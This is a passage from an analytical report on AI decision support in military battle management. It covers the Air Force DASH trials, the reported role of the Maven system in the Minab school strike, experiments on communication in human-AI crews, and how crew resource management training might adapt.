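| | DASH 1, April | DASH 2, July | DASH 3, September |
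|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Decide which actions against an object are possible, permitted and desirable | Match a weapon system to a target | Build complete courses of action |
| Software teams | Four from industry, one military | Six from industry, one military | Six from industry, one military |
| Operators | US and Canadian | US Air Force | US, Canadian and British |
| Speed | Decisions seven times faster with the AI | Software under 10 seconds; people about 16 minutes | Software under 1 minute; people about 19 minutes |
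| Quality | Software errors on par with human errors | Software accuracy on par with people | Best tool 97% valid; people 48% |
| Score for people using the AI | Speed only | Tested, but the main figures describe the software | None published |

In DASH 1, which had the clearest comparison, battle managers worked through a combat scenario with their existing tools and then a similar one with the new software (Henley, 2025, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*). The human-machine team's average decision time was about a seventh of what it had been with the existing tools. The software also responded to more than twice as many dilemmas as the people alone and generated three times as many valid solutions. The run with the AI always came second, so practice may explain some of the gain, though probably not most of a sevenfold one. Henley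 does not say how many people took part or how many errors the teams made with the software.

In DASH 2, two vendors each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025). The department puts the software's output at 30 times that of human-only teams. Seventy per cent of one tool's recommendations were valid, and a single adjustment would have raised this above 90 per cent. The final demonstrations compared people working with and without the software, and a human-performance unit collected data on workload and teamwork, but the department's account gives no figures for workload or teamwork.

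About a month later, Major General Robert Claude, who helped lead the trials, gave reporters a more cautious account. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that the software produced ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while the human staff produced three in about 16 minutes, but some of the software's were not completely viable. Claude's example, reported in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, was the software's choice of a weapon with an infrared sensor for use in cloudy weather. A reader would need to know both the weapon and the forecast to spot such an error. Claude blamed the two-week schedule, which left no time to build in checks.

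The official claim that the software's accuracy is "on par" with people's can still be true, because people made mistakes too. But the software's mistakes may be harder to catch, because the planners are checking options they did not build.

In *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Henley reports that 97 per cent of the options from the best of several tools in DASH 3 were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 per cent of those people generated. The Air Force intends people to use the software, but these figures do not measure how well people perform with it. Henley gives no scores for the other tools.

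Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the Air Force team behind the trials, listed further caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers had deliberately given the operators problems outside their normal training, such as protecting a disabled navy ship, and had put them under stress. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of documents beforehand, and people often forgot or misremembered the contents. The winning company had reworked all the spreadsheets and text so that its software could read them. Ohlund also said that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

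The result is still relevant because crews in a real war will also face unfamiliar problems under stress, when software that stores every page is useful. But the 48 per cent is a poor estimate of how well experienced planners do their usual work. DASH 3 may also have missed the kind of error that appeared in DASH 2. The simulation did not fully include weather, so staff introduced effects such as airfield closures by hand.

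The trials continued in May 2026, when six industry teams and one military team combined tools for all three decisions into a single workflow (Henley, 2026, *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*). Captain Adam Sochia said that a week earlier his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour to complete one tasking, and that it could now complete five or six in that time. Some of that gain may come from the week's practice, and his remark does not cover accuracy. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) reports that Ohlund saw a significant acceleration in the early data, though the analysis was still under way.

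Linking tools makes checking more important. If each of three tools were right 95 per cent of the time and their errors were independent, all three would be right about 86 per cent of the time. The procedure therefore has to specify whether someone checks the output between tools or only at the end, when an early mistake may be hard to recognise.

The next round took place in July, according to a photo caption in the U.S. Air Force's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (2026). According to Henley's article on that round, the crews worked both with and without the vendors' tools, and software measured each run as it happened. This is the comparison DASH 3 lacked, but the article contains no results.

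### More options than anyone can check

The DASH 2 figures show why faster software requires a new procedure. Six thousand solutions to 20 problems is 300 per problem. If a qualified person needs 30 seconds to check one solution, checking all 300 would take 150 minutes, but an hour divided among 20 problems leaves three minutes for each. In three minutes, one checker could examine six of the 300 solutions, and examining all of them would take 50 checkers.

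The commander needs only one good option, and if 70 per cent are valid, a checker who takes them in random order will usually reach a valid one at the first or second attempt. A surplus of options is therefore not a problem in itself. But the purpose of having 300 options is to find a better one than the staff would have thought of, which requires comparing them. If people have no time to do that, the software or its settings will determine which few they see.

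The checks will also miss some errors. Suppose a checker passes every valid option but catches only half of the faulty ones, which is plausible for mistakes like the infrared weapon. If 70 per cent of the tool's options are valid, 85 of every 100 would pass, and 15 of those 85 would be faulty, or more than one in six. If 97 per cent are valid, about one in 66 of the options that pass would be faulty. Improving the tool therefore makes the process much safer, even if the checker gets no better.

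Checking also reduces the gain in speed. Breaking Defense calculated that the software in DASH 2 produced options about 400 times as fast as people did. If somebody then spends 30 seconds checking each of the ten options, the whole job takes a little over five minutes instead of 16, which is about three times as fast and still yields more options. That would be a major improvement for a headquarters, but planners who expected a 400-fold gain would set impossible time limits.

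A usable procedure has to say how the options are to be reduced and who is responsible for each stage. For a headquarters that receives 300 options, it might work as follows:

- Before the operation, a weapons specialist and a weather officer write rules that exclude known errors, such as infrared weapons under cloud. The software applies them to every option.
- The software groups options that differ only in detail and forwards one from each group, up to a limit of six.
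- A planner who did not write the rules checks those six against sources outside the software, and has the authority to reject them all.
- After the operation, or in a quiet period, another officer examines a random sample of the discarded options to see whether the filter is removing good ones.

The rules catch only errors that somebody has thought of. The planner may notice others, but is unlikely to notice many with 30 seconds for each option. Limiting the AI to narrow tasks would help. Major General Luke Cropsey, who ran the Air Force's command-and-control programmes, argues in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* that operators still have a good intuition of what the result should look like in narrow uses. Once the software combines aircraft, satellites, cyber operations and refuelling in one plan, few people have that intuition for the whole plan.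 The procedure may then need more time and several checkers with different specialities.

### Maven and the strikes on Iran

The same problem has appeared in a real war. US Central Command used Palantir's command and intelligence platform, the Maven Smart System, in Operation Epic Fury, which began with strikes on Iran on 28 February 2026. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that commanders mainly use such systems to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible. As a result, software proposes more of the targets at the start of the targeting procedure, and people spend more of their time verifying and approving them.

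A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but the checks were not necessarily hasty. If each target took one person half an hour to check, the total would be 500 hours, which about 63 people could cover in eight-hour shifts. A large headquarters can find 63 people, and staff may have checked many of the targets long before the war. The pace shows only that the procedure needed many people to check targets, rather than a single approving officer.

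The dispute is about a strike that hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on the first day. The strike and the heavy loss of life are well established, but the counts differ. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) cites reports that more than 120 children were killed. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), a United Nations mission counted 157 deaths, attributed them to a US airstrike and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

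How the school became a target is less certain. EconoTimes relays a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the site. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) traces the error to an intelligence record that nobody had adequately updated after the site changed. Both are press accounts. By 23 October the Pentagon had not published its inquiry, and AI's role in the strike was unresolved.

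The US military has not officially accepted responsibility. Its main reported response is that Central Command has tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led that command, said in October that AI had helped with the targeting but that he believed a human had made the final decision. Other former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems had largely performed as programmed and that the people behind them may be unable to keep up.

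Petraeus may well be right, but a person can make a decision without having the means to discover the error. Oliverio reports that witnesses at the September hearing in Congress similarly warned that human approval may not be enough. In *The Evolution of the Loop* (2026), which Kunal Chauhan posted on a US Army blog, James Giordano and Elise Annett use the term "cognitive compression" for the shrinking interval between detecting something and acting on it. They argue that this can leave too little room for meaningful human intervention.

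At Minab, however, the main problem may have been an outdated intelligence record rather than a lack of time. If the press accounts are correct, an officer with a whole hour could have compared Maven's recommendation with that record, found that they matched and approved the strike. Only a source independent of the record, such as a recent image that somebody had examined for this purpose, could have exposed the mistake. Central Command's new AI checks also need an independent source. If the verifying software reads the same outdated record as the software that proposes the target, it will confirm the error faster than the officer would have.

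## How communication within the team changes

In the invented cell, the independent source that could expose a mistake is usually a colleague, such as the data-link operator who knows where the slow aircraft took off. That knowledge affects the commander's decision only if the operator mentions it or somebody asks. An AI component can change how often people volunteer such information or ask for it, even if it sends few messages itself.

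### Pushing and pulling information

Pushing information means telling a teammate something before the teammate asks, and pulling means asking for it. For example, the data-link operator pushes information by announcing where the slow aircraft came from, while the commander pulls it by asking whether a neighbouring battery knows anything about the aircraft. The commander ends up with the same fact either way, but the pull takes two messages instead of one and interrupts the operator. A pull also happens only if the commander suspects there is something to ask about.

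Asking for information also takes longer than being sent it without a request, especially when crews type. Cooke, Demir and McNeese (2016) found in *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* that recipients took an average of 10.5 seconds to open a text message, whereas crews on headsets heard each other at once. At that rate, information sent without a request arrives after about 10 seconds, while a question and its answer take about 21 seconds, not counting the typing.

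A teammate that never volunteers information forces the others to ask for it. They have to remember what it knows, foresee when they will need that information and ask early enough to get an answer. Human crews seem to need to ask less as they gain experience. In one of the experiments by Cooke and colleagues, 20 crews gave unprompted status updates more often over five missions. Questions about other members' status fell from an average of 12.5 in the first mission to 8.3 in the fifth, though this drop was not statistically significant by the usual standard. These changes probably happened because people learned what their colleagues needed and when. If a software teammate cannot learn this, its colleagues have to keep asking.

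Sending more messages does not in itself improve a team's performance. In the same experiment, crews that sent more messages tended to score slightly lower. The correlation was weak (−0.34), and with 20 crews it could be chance, or crews in trouble may have had more to discuss. Pushing information is useful when a particular colleague is about to need it.

### The simulated aircraft

In a series of experiments with a simulated remotely piloted aircraft, researchers at Arizona State University studied how a machine teammate affects the pushing and pulling of information. A crew of three had to photograph targets on the ground. The navigator planned the route and knew the speed and altitude limits at each point. The pilot flew the aircraft. The photographer set the camera and needed a certain speed and altitude for a good picture.

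For each target, the most efficient exchange had three stages. The navigator gave the pilot the target's details, the pilot and the photographer agreed on a speed and altitude, and the photographer told the other two whether the picture was good. If the navigator was late with the details, the pilot had to ask for them, and the aircraft might arrive at the wrong altitude. If the photographer forgot to report a good picture, the pilot might circle a target the crew had already finished with.

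In the two experiments described here, each crew flew five 40-minute missions. The first four had 11 or 12 targets, and the fifth had 20. Crews communicated only by text chat. The researchers varied only the pilot, who was in the middle of the exchange.

### Believing that the pilot is a machine

The experiment with 20 crews tested whether merely believing that a teammate is a computer changes how people talk. In every crew, the pilot was a human volunteer, like the other two members, and sat in a separate room. In ten crews, the researchers told the navigator and the photographer that their pilot was a computer. The pilots in those crews did not know that their teammates had been told this. The other ten crews knew that their pilot was human.

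*The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations* (2019), which summarises this experiment and two later ones, reports that the crews who believed the pilot was a machine planned less and handled targets less efficiently. They also liked the pilot more and reported a lower workload. The lower workload is not necessarily an improvement, since the crews may have felt less busy because they planned less.

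The misled crews also made more suggestions, 696 against 511, nearly all from the navigator and the photographer. Cooke and colleagues think this was because people felt a greater need to control a machine than a human colleague. But the difference in suggestions fell short of the usual standard of statistical significance, so it is only weak evidence.

Other evidence is also weaker than it appears in the 2019 summary. The two groups had almost the same overall score, about 256 points with the supposed machine and 259 with the acknowledged human. Planning was not among the behaviours that differed significantly in the original 2016 report, and the results on planning and target efficiency come from a later analysis of the same crews. When the researchers asked the misled participants whether they had ever suspected that the pilot was human, 90 per cent said yes. The researchers acknowledge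 that the question invited that answer, but many participants may never have fully believed the story.

The published accounts also disagree about the comparison crews. According to the 2016 report, the researchers told these crews that the pilot was at another location. According to the 2019 summary, all three members saw each other and signed their consent forms together. If they met, part of the difference may come from meeting the pilot in person rather than from any belief about machines.

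Early impressions of such experiments can be misleading too. Based on preliminary observations, Cooke and Myers (2013) reported in *Issues Relevant for Synthetic Teammate* that crews ignored the supposed machine and sent it terse messages. The final counts show that those crews sent slightly more messages than the other crews, 109 per mission against 102, but not how long the messages were or how many went to the pilot.

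Believing that a teammate is an AI can also improve communication. *From testbeds to high-stakes work* (Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026), a review of 104 studies, describes a 2021 emergency-response experiment by Musick and colleagues in which people who thought they were working with autonomous agents coordinated and communicated more effectively than all-human teams. It is therefore reasonable to expect that telling a crew "this is an AI" will affect how its members communicate, but not to assume that the effect will be harmful.

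### A software pilot, an untrained pilot and an expert

In the next experiment the machine was real. Thirty crews flew the missions, ten with each of three kinds of pilot:

- a software pilot, which the US Air Force Research Laboratory had built from about 2,400 if-then rules and a vocabulary of 58,000 words
- an untrained human pilot, recruited in the same way as the rest of the crew
- a trained experimenter, who followed a script for asking colleagues for information at the right times

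The software could misread ordinary chat, so the researchers gave participants a template for writing to it.

| Average result | Software pilot | Untrained human pilot | Trained experimenter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall team score | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Target efficiency | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Pilot's own score | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Status updates | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |
| Questions about others' status, first and fifth mission | 5.5, then 5.8 | 14.2, then 7.4 | 17.9, then 12.7 |
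| Repeated requests | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.41 |

Crews with a software pilot did about as well overall as crews with an untrained human pilot, since the difference between 293 and 249 was not statistically significant. The crews with a software pilot were significantly worse at handling individual targets, scoring 46 points lower on target efficiency. This score starts at 1,000 points, and a crew loses one point for each second spent at the target and 200 for a bad or missed photograph. The 46-point gap is therefore equivalent to 46 extra seconds at every target, or one more bad or missed photograph at roughly every fourth target.

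The crews with the trained experimenter did best on both measures. Their odds of successfully handling a surprise, such as a new target in the middle of a mission, were also about four times those of the crews with an untrained pilot and about seven times those of the crews with the software.

The crews' messages may be part of the reason. According to *The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations*, crews that sent more information without being asked tended to score higher and respond better to surprises. The crews with the software pilot sent the fewest status updates and had to repeat requests most often. Both groups with a human pilot asked fewer questions as they gained practice, but the crews with the software pilot did not.

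According to the table, the crews with a software pilot sent about 15 status updates and asked only five or six questions about each other's status, fewer than either of the other groups. Both publications say these crews pulled more information than they pushed, which the counts do not show. The researchers may have counted other kinds of message as pushes or pulls. On the published figures, it is safer to conclude that these crews exchanged less information of both kinds and that their habits hardly developed.

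The experimenter's crews asked the most questions at first, probably because the script consisted largely of questions. By the fifth mission they were asking nearly a third fewer, and they sent more updates than any other crews. Asking a question at the right time can apparently both obtain a fact and show a colleague what to send next time without a reminder. Cooke and colleagues regard this as training that happens during the work.

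But good questions cannot explain the whole difference in scores. The individual scores show that the experimenter was also a better pilot, and good flying helps a crew whatever its members write to each other. In four missions, technical faults made the software stop interacting with its crew, and the researchers replaced those scores with statistical estimates. A crew whose pilot stops communicating will do badly for reasons that have little to do with pushing or pulling information.

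### Determinism: how far the talk repeats itself

Counts of pushes and pulls don't measure the pattern of the conversation. Two crews can send the same number of messages, one in strict rotation and the other in no recognisable order. The Arizona researchers measured this difference with a statistic called determinism.

The researchers divided each mission into minutes and noted which of the three team members sent a message in each. Two minutes match if the same people wrote and the same people stayed silent. The matches can be plotted on a square grid with the minutes of the mission along both sides and a dot, called a recurrent point, wherever two minutes match. Only the dots above the main diagonal count, because the two halves of the grid mirror each other.

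If minutes 1, 2 and 3 match minutes 11, 12 and 13, the three dots form a diagonal line, because a whole sequence has come round again. A dot on its own means only that one minute happened to resemble another. Determinism is the share of all recurrent points that form diagonal lines:

DET = [sum of l × P(l) for all l ≥ lmin] ÷ [sum of l × P(l) for all l ≥ 1]

l is the length of a line in dots, P(l) is the number of lines of that length, and lmin is the shortest length that counts as a line. The following example sets lmin at two and uses three invented crews. Every member writes in two of six minutes, and the crews differ only in the order in which members write.

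| Crew | Who writes in minutes 1 to 6 | Matching minutes | Determinism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rigid | Navigator, pilot, photographer, navigator, pilot, photographer | 1 and 4, 2 and 5, 3 and 6: one line of three | 3 ÷ 3 = 100% |
| In between | Navigator, pilot, photographer, photographer, navigator, pilot | 1 and 5, 2 and 6: one line of two; 3 and 4: a single dot | 2 ÷ 3 = 67% |
| Erratic | Navigator, pilot, photographer, pilot, navigator, photographer | 1 and 5, 2 and 4, 3 and 6: three single dots | 0 ÷ 3 = 0% |

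The crew in between has one line of length two and one single dot, so the numerator is 2 × 1 = 2 and the denominator is (1 × 1) + (2 × 1) = 3.

In the experiment with three kinds of pilot, crews with the software pilot were the most rigid and crews with an untrained human pilot were the most erratic. Crews with an experimenter as pilot fell in between and performed best. The researchers call these crews "metastable", meaning that they have a routine but can leave it and return. This plausibly explains their better performance. The pilot of an erratic crew cannot predict when the navigator's details will arrive, while the members of a rigid crew may keep to their usual speaking order even when a new target appears and the photographer needs to speak first.

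*The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations* illustrates these findings with percentages from single crews that the researchers chose as examples, not with group averages. The figure is 77.6 per cent for a crew with a supposed machine pilot and 46 per cent for a comparison crew. For the crews with the software, the untrained pilot and the experimenter, the figures are 52, 34 and 47 per cent respectively. In the experiment on belief, the 2016 analysis of the message logs found no significant difference in determinism between the two groups.

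The examples also show that no fixed percentage indicates a good crew. In the experiment on belief, 46 per cent illustrates less predictable communication, while in the next experiment 47 per cent illustrates the ideal middle. The measure works only for comparing crews that do the same task under the same conditions.

Silence also makes determinism harder to interpret, because minutes in which nobody writes match each other too. In the example crew with the software pilot, determinism tended to be higher when all three members were silent. A high value may therefore mean that a crew has a firm routine or that it has stopped communicating, and someone has to read the messages to find out which. The finding that a middle level of determinism is best also comes from comparing three kinds of pilot that differed in skill as well as in how they communicated.

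### How one member changes everybody's talk

The Arizona researchers consider entrainment one of their most important findings. Entrainment is when one member, here the pilot, gradually changes how the others communicate, including with each other. The navigator and the photographer were ordinary volunteers in all 30 crews, yet their crews developed different habits depending on who or what was flying. In the invented cell, a list that never includes reasons might similarly lead the identification officer to announce identities without reasons, although no experiment has tested this.

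The published totals support entrainment only indirectly, because they do not separate the pilot's messages from those of the other two crew members. *How Packaging of Information in Conversation Is Impacted by Communication Medium* (Bibyk, Blaha and Myers, 2021) looks more closely at the navigators' wording. It compares crews from the software-pilot experiment with crews from two earlier experiments, one using speech and the other text. It examines how navigators told pilots about the three possible restrictions at each point: speed, altitude and the radius within which the aircraft had to pass.

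Navigators who could choose their own wording developed shortcuts. In the speech experiment, only 40 to 50 per cent of their messages covered all three restrictions, because they often left out those that did not apply and relied on the pilot to understand. Most settled on a preferred order for the restrictions in the first mission, and the order varied between crews. People normally talk this way when they work together. In a well-known experiment that Bibyk and colleagues recount, pairs of people identifying abstract figures began with long descriptions of someone skating with both arms out and ended by saying "the ice skater".

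In the experiment with the software pilot, the software could not connect details spread over several messages, so the researchers told all 30 crews to put everything about a point into one message. About 90 per cent of messages covered everything, even restrictions that did not apply. Nearly all the crews gave speed first, then altitude, then radius. Bibyk and colleagues suspect that the navigators copied this order from the example in their instructions. Twenty of the crews had no software pilot, but their navigators still wrote in a form designed for one.

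The human crews could not develop their own shorthand, which weakens the comparison between the three kinds of pilot. This restriction may have held the crews back, so the true gap between human and software teammates could be wider than the measured one. Bibyk and colleagues think the freedom to choose a routine may help explain why the earlier text crews outperformed some of the later ones.

It also shows how an AI component could change communication in a real crew without anyone intending it. If the software needs an identity in a fixed format, the crew may start using that format with each other too. Standard formats prevent misunderstandings, which is why armed forces already use so many. The risk is that the crew stops making remarks that don't fit the format.

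Entrainment does not extend to everything people say. In *The Dynamics of Trust and Verbal Anthropmorphism in Human-Autonomy Teaming*, Cohen, Demir and colleagues counted how often crews wrote about a supposed software pilot as a person or as a thing, and found no reliable overall change across ten missions.

### Differences from a military crew

Most participants were students in their early twenties who worked together for a day. Military crews have ranks, so a junior member may hesitate to push unwelcome information to an officer. Crews may also train together for months, and the established habits of experienced crews might protect them from entrainment or make the disruption worse. The experiments cannot show which is more likely.

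Typing probably affected the results as well. In a separate comparison of 20 crews, Cooke and colleagues found that crews using text coordinated in a more stable pattern than crews using headsets. Typing may therefore explain some of the rigidity in the software pilot's crews, although the human crews in the same experiment also typed. Text also removes the chance for others in an operations room to overhear a conversation and correct it, because a message reaches only its addressees.

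The greatest difference is in the software. The pilot was a rule-based program from before 2019, with little ability to handle free language. Current language models would not need the template and would probably cause fewer repeated requests. But the program was also poor at identifying what information its teammates needed and when, even though it could communicate and identify what it needed. Fluent language does not automatically solve that problem, because a system can phrase a message perfectly and still send it after the photographer has missed the target.

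### Studies from 2025 and 2026

The review by Kargarnovin and colleagues, which covers research published up to August 2025, concludes that human-AI teams benefit more from timely, well-structured communication that suits the situation than from a greater amount of communication. Only eight of its 104 studies are mainly about communication, and the review did not formally grade the studies' quality, so this conclusion summarizes scattered results rather than a measured effect.

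In 2024, Zhou and Gorman compared human-AI crews with all-human crews on a remotely piloted aircraft task. The most useful finding for a crew's procedures is that performance depended more on a stable sequence of who communicated with whom, including clear handovers from one person to the next, than on rigid timing, which did not separate the effective crews from the others.

If good crews keep a fixed order but let the intervals vary, this fits with the finding that rigid crews do badly. Determinism measured minute by minute mixes order with timing. Suppose the navigator, the pilot and the photographer always write in that order, with one silent minute after the navigator in the first round and one after the pilot in the second. No two neighbouring matches then have the same spacing, so determinism is 0 per cent even though the order never changed.

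For the invented cell, this supports a procedure that fixes the order of the reports but allows some variation in the time between them. The ten-second limit for checking the list still applies, but the data-link operator doesn't need to report at exactly the same interval every time.

The review also describes what people want from an AI teammate. Zhang and colleagues found in 2023 that people preferred one that volunteered information and replied quickly, but sent fewer messages once the team had a routine. Human crews develop in the same way. In a 2024 study of fast-paced teamwork, people often preferred an AI that spoke, although visual cues could reduce their workload. The review recommends combining short speech with concise visual cues. In an operations room, the speech would have to be very short because it competes with the crew's own reports.

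Communication can also become harder even when performance does not fall. Xu and colleagues (2024) gave human and mixed human-AI teams a complex design problem, then changed the conditions. The mixed teams did not necessarily perform worse, but their communication increased more sharply after the change and their results varied more. Their members also judged communication poorer and the team less cohesive, even when performance was similar. A test that records only the final score would miss this extra effort, which could matter on a long watch.

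*Artificial social intelligence in teamwork* (Bendell, Williams and colleagues, 2025) examines a different role for AI, advising a crew on its teamwork. It analyses 1,095 of the 1,160 trials in its dataset. Teams of three played online in a version of the video game Minecraft, where they had to find and dispose of bombs. Many bombs needed several coloured tools in the right order, and nobody could carry all three colours. Using the first tool started a 15-second countdown, so members had to know in advance who had the next one.

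Each team had one of two AI advisors, RITA or ATLAS. Both were working programs, whereas most experiments of this kind use a hidden person who pretends to be an AI. The advisors monitored the players' movements, actions and messages. They pushed information about the team itself but did not tell anyone where the bombs were. They pointed out gaps in what members knew, suggested ways to stay aware of each other and advised on sharing the work.

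Bendell and colleagues found no clear performance benefit from the AI advisor compared with what they would expect from human-only teams. Teams with more relevant skills seemed to benefit most from its advice about sharing the work. Higher-scoring teams also thought better of their own teamwork, but their scores had almost no effect on their opinion of the advisor. This may be because players did not regard it as a teammate and gave it neither credit nor blame.

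The way players communicated with the advisor may have limited its usefulness. Its messages appeared as text boxes while players were busy with bombs, and players could answer only by choosing from prepared replies, so they could not explain why they thought advice was wrong. The advisors also had no memory of earlier missions, so they could give veterans the same simple advice as beginners. One person took part in 131 trials, and only 276 different people produced all 1,095 analysed trials, so the dataset is less varied than its size suggests.

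Neither the dataset nor the review shows what happens when a crew can talk freely with a current language model. The dataset's players had fixed replies, and the review does not separate its communication findings by how fluent the AI was. The older experiment on belief comes closer in one respect, because the supposed machine was a human with a full command of language. If the later analysis is right, crews still planned less with the supposed machine.

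Designers who added a chat function to the cell's ranking software would therefore still have to decide which facts the AI should send unprompted, to whom and at which step. For example, when a newly entered identity changes the top three, the software could show the data-link operator which piece of data caused the change. The operator could compare that data with what the people in the room had just heard and mention any difference in the next report. If the software announced every such change to all five people, it could drown out a more important remark from a colleague.

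## How non-technical skills change and how crews are trained in them

In the rewritten procedure, the data-link operator may have to call "list disputed" while the commander is looking at the same list and ready to act on it. The operator has to notice the problem, interrupt a superior and give a reason within ten seconds. These are non-technical skills, and most proposals for training people to work with AI start from the way airlines teach them.

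### Crew resource management and behavioural markers

Crew resource management (CRM) is training in how to use all available information, equipment and people to operate safely and efficiently. *Crew Resource Management for Automated Teammates (CRM-A)*, a NASA paper by Shively, Lachter and colleagues, traces it to the 1970s. Mechanical failures had become much rarer by then, and most new accidents came from the way crews worked. One airliner ran out of fuel, and another crashed after a faulty landing-gear indicator distracted its crew. A simulator study then suggested that a crew's performance was related to how the captain led and communicated.

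Early courses borrowed their material from business schools and assessed pilots' personalities and leadership styles. Pilots did not like them much, and instructors could not easily tell whether a change of attitude affected how pilots behaved in the cockpit. Over about two decades, airlines shifted the focus to behaviour that instructors can observe, which pilots now practise in full flight simulators together with their technical skills. Earlier generations of pilots were supposed to be nearly perfect, so they tended to play down their mistakes. Current training teaches crews to expect errors, catch them and correct them.

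A behavioural marker is an observable act, good or poor, that a trained rater scores. For example, "tells the room that a radar has stopped updating" can be a marker because a rater can hear it, but "understands the air picture" cannot, because understanding happens in a person's head.

An AI component makes non-technical skills harder to rate because crew members silently read some of the information they used to say aloud. An operator checking the ranked list looks the same as one merely accepting it. The spoken "list agrees" gives the rater something to score, but an operator can say it without checking the list.

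### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the US Navy cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655, a scheduled Airbus flight. *Shoot Dont Shoot* (2021), an Australian study of such errors from the Air Power Development Centre, is dedicated to the 290 people who died and to the sailors in the ship's combat information centre. Dutton writes in *Learning from Disasters* that the crew mistook the climbing airliner for a descending military aircraft. A month later, US authorities acknowledged that it had been in the commercial flight corridor at 12,000 feet, according to Moore County Airport's *Today in Aviation History*.

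The ship's Aegis radar system seems to have supplied the right data. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Air Incident*, from August 1988, reports that the men in the command centre misinterpreted it. They had trained on Aegis for a full year, including simulated combat. The navy's investigators blamed nerves after a gun battle with Iranian speedboats a few minutes earlier. That explains why somebody might misread a display, but not why colleagues in the same room didn't correct the mistake. Anyone who compared the supposed descent with the altitude readings could have caught it.

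Better software might not have saved the airliner. If the identification officer in the hypothetical cell wrongly declared an airliner hostile, the commander would probably see it move up the list. The higher ranking would seem to confirm the officer's judgement, even though it was based on that judgement.

McCarthy, Johnston and Paris, in *Toward Development of a Tactical Decision Making Under Stress Integrated Trainer*, link the navy's later research to two incidents. In one, the 1987 attack on the frigate Stark, the commander did not fire on an approaching aircraft that he believed was harmless, and members of his crew died. Telling crews to be more cautious about firing would have addressed the error in the other incident but not this one. The research programme, Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, spent its first seven years studying the separate effects of training and decision-support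 displays on combat teams, then turned to their combined effect. The navy was treating display design and crew training as two remedies and did not assume that either could replace the other.

### NASA's proposal for automated teammates

Shively and colleagues propose extending CRM to software that works as a member of the crew. Their proposal relies on two-way communication and working agreements. Two-way communication lets people give the software information it lacks. If a passenger falls ill, for example, the pilot may have more information than the software about the hospitals near each airport. In a working agreement, the crew and the software's designers settle in advance who does what and under which conditions. An agreement might let the software follow a route by itself until it detects a hazard, then require a person's confirmation before it continues.

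The proposal applies ordinary CRM techniques to the software too. The crew would brief it before a flight and again when the situation changed. The software would also monitor the crew, and in an extreme case, such as an incapacitated pilot, it might have the authority to take control. A weapons crew should be very wary of giving software that authority, because a wrong diagnosis could launch a missile rather than land an aircraft.

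Shively and colleagues base their proposal on experience with human crews and ran no experiment. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *TG of the Month* also warns that assuming AI teammates need the same skills as human ones may not be appropriate. The proposal is still useful as a checklist, because most of its questions apply whether the crew regards the software as a colleague or a tool.

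### What changes in each skill

The example markers below are for the invented cell, and nobody has tested them. The last column describes the evidence that AI or automation changes each skill.

| Skill | Good behaviour | Poor behaviour | Evidence of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation awareness | The radar operator warns that the list relies on an old radar position | The radar operator reads out the top track without looking at the radar | Experiments on automation; only argued for a whole crew with AI |
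| Decision-making | The commander asks for a reason to doubt the top track | The commander approves the top track before hearing its identity | Experiments, mostly on individuals |
| Communication | The data-link operator says unasked where the slow aircraft took off | The data-link operator assumes that everyone has seen it on the screen | Experiments on crews in simulators |
| Teamwork | The weapons controller takes over the list check from a busy colleague and says so | Two people each assume that the other is checking the list | Mostly argued |
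| Leadership | The commander says before the watch who may switch the list off | The commander ignores a call of "list disputed" | Argued |
| Workload and stress | The identification officer announces an overload and hands over two tracks | The identification officer goes quiet and accepts the AI's order | Experiments on individuals; argued for crews |

**Situation awareness** now includes knowing what information the software has. Even two pilots can understand the same situation differently, for example if one hears an instruction to descend to 27,000 feet and the other hears 26,000. Shively and colleagues expect the problem to be worse between people and software, because the software takes in more sensor data than anyone can read but may miss what people in the room understand. Experiments have shown that automation can reduce situation awareness. The idea that briefing the software would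 restore it is untested.

In **decision-making**, CRM teaches crew members to suggest alternatives and consider the consequences of each, with the motto "what is right, not who is right". An AI component shows one alternative before the discussion starts. Shively and colleagues want software that can evaluate a person's option, explain its own and compare the two, which the automation of their time typically could not do. Current language models can do all three in words, although a fluent explanation may not be the real basis for the recommendation. In the drone experiment, in which each person worked alone, more people left wrong labels uncorrected as autonomy rose.

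The evidence on **communication** is the best, because the experiments with simulated aircraft used crews and counted their messages. Crew resource management had to teach subordinates to speak up and superiors to listen. Rank doesn't inhibit software, so the remaining problem is getting people to listen to it. A pilot can touch the shoulder of a colleague who isn't listening, and Shively and colleagues ask what the equivalent would be for software. In an operations room, a louder alarm would also interrupt four other people.

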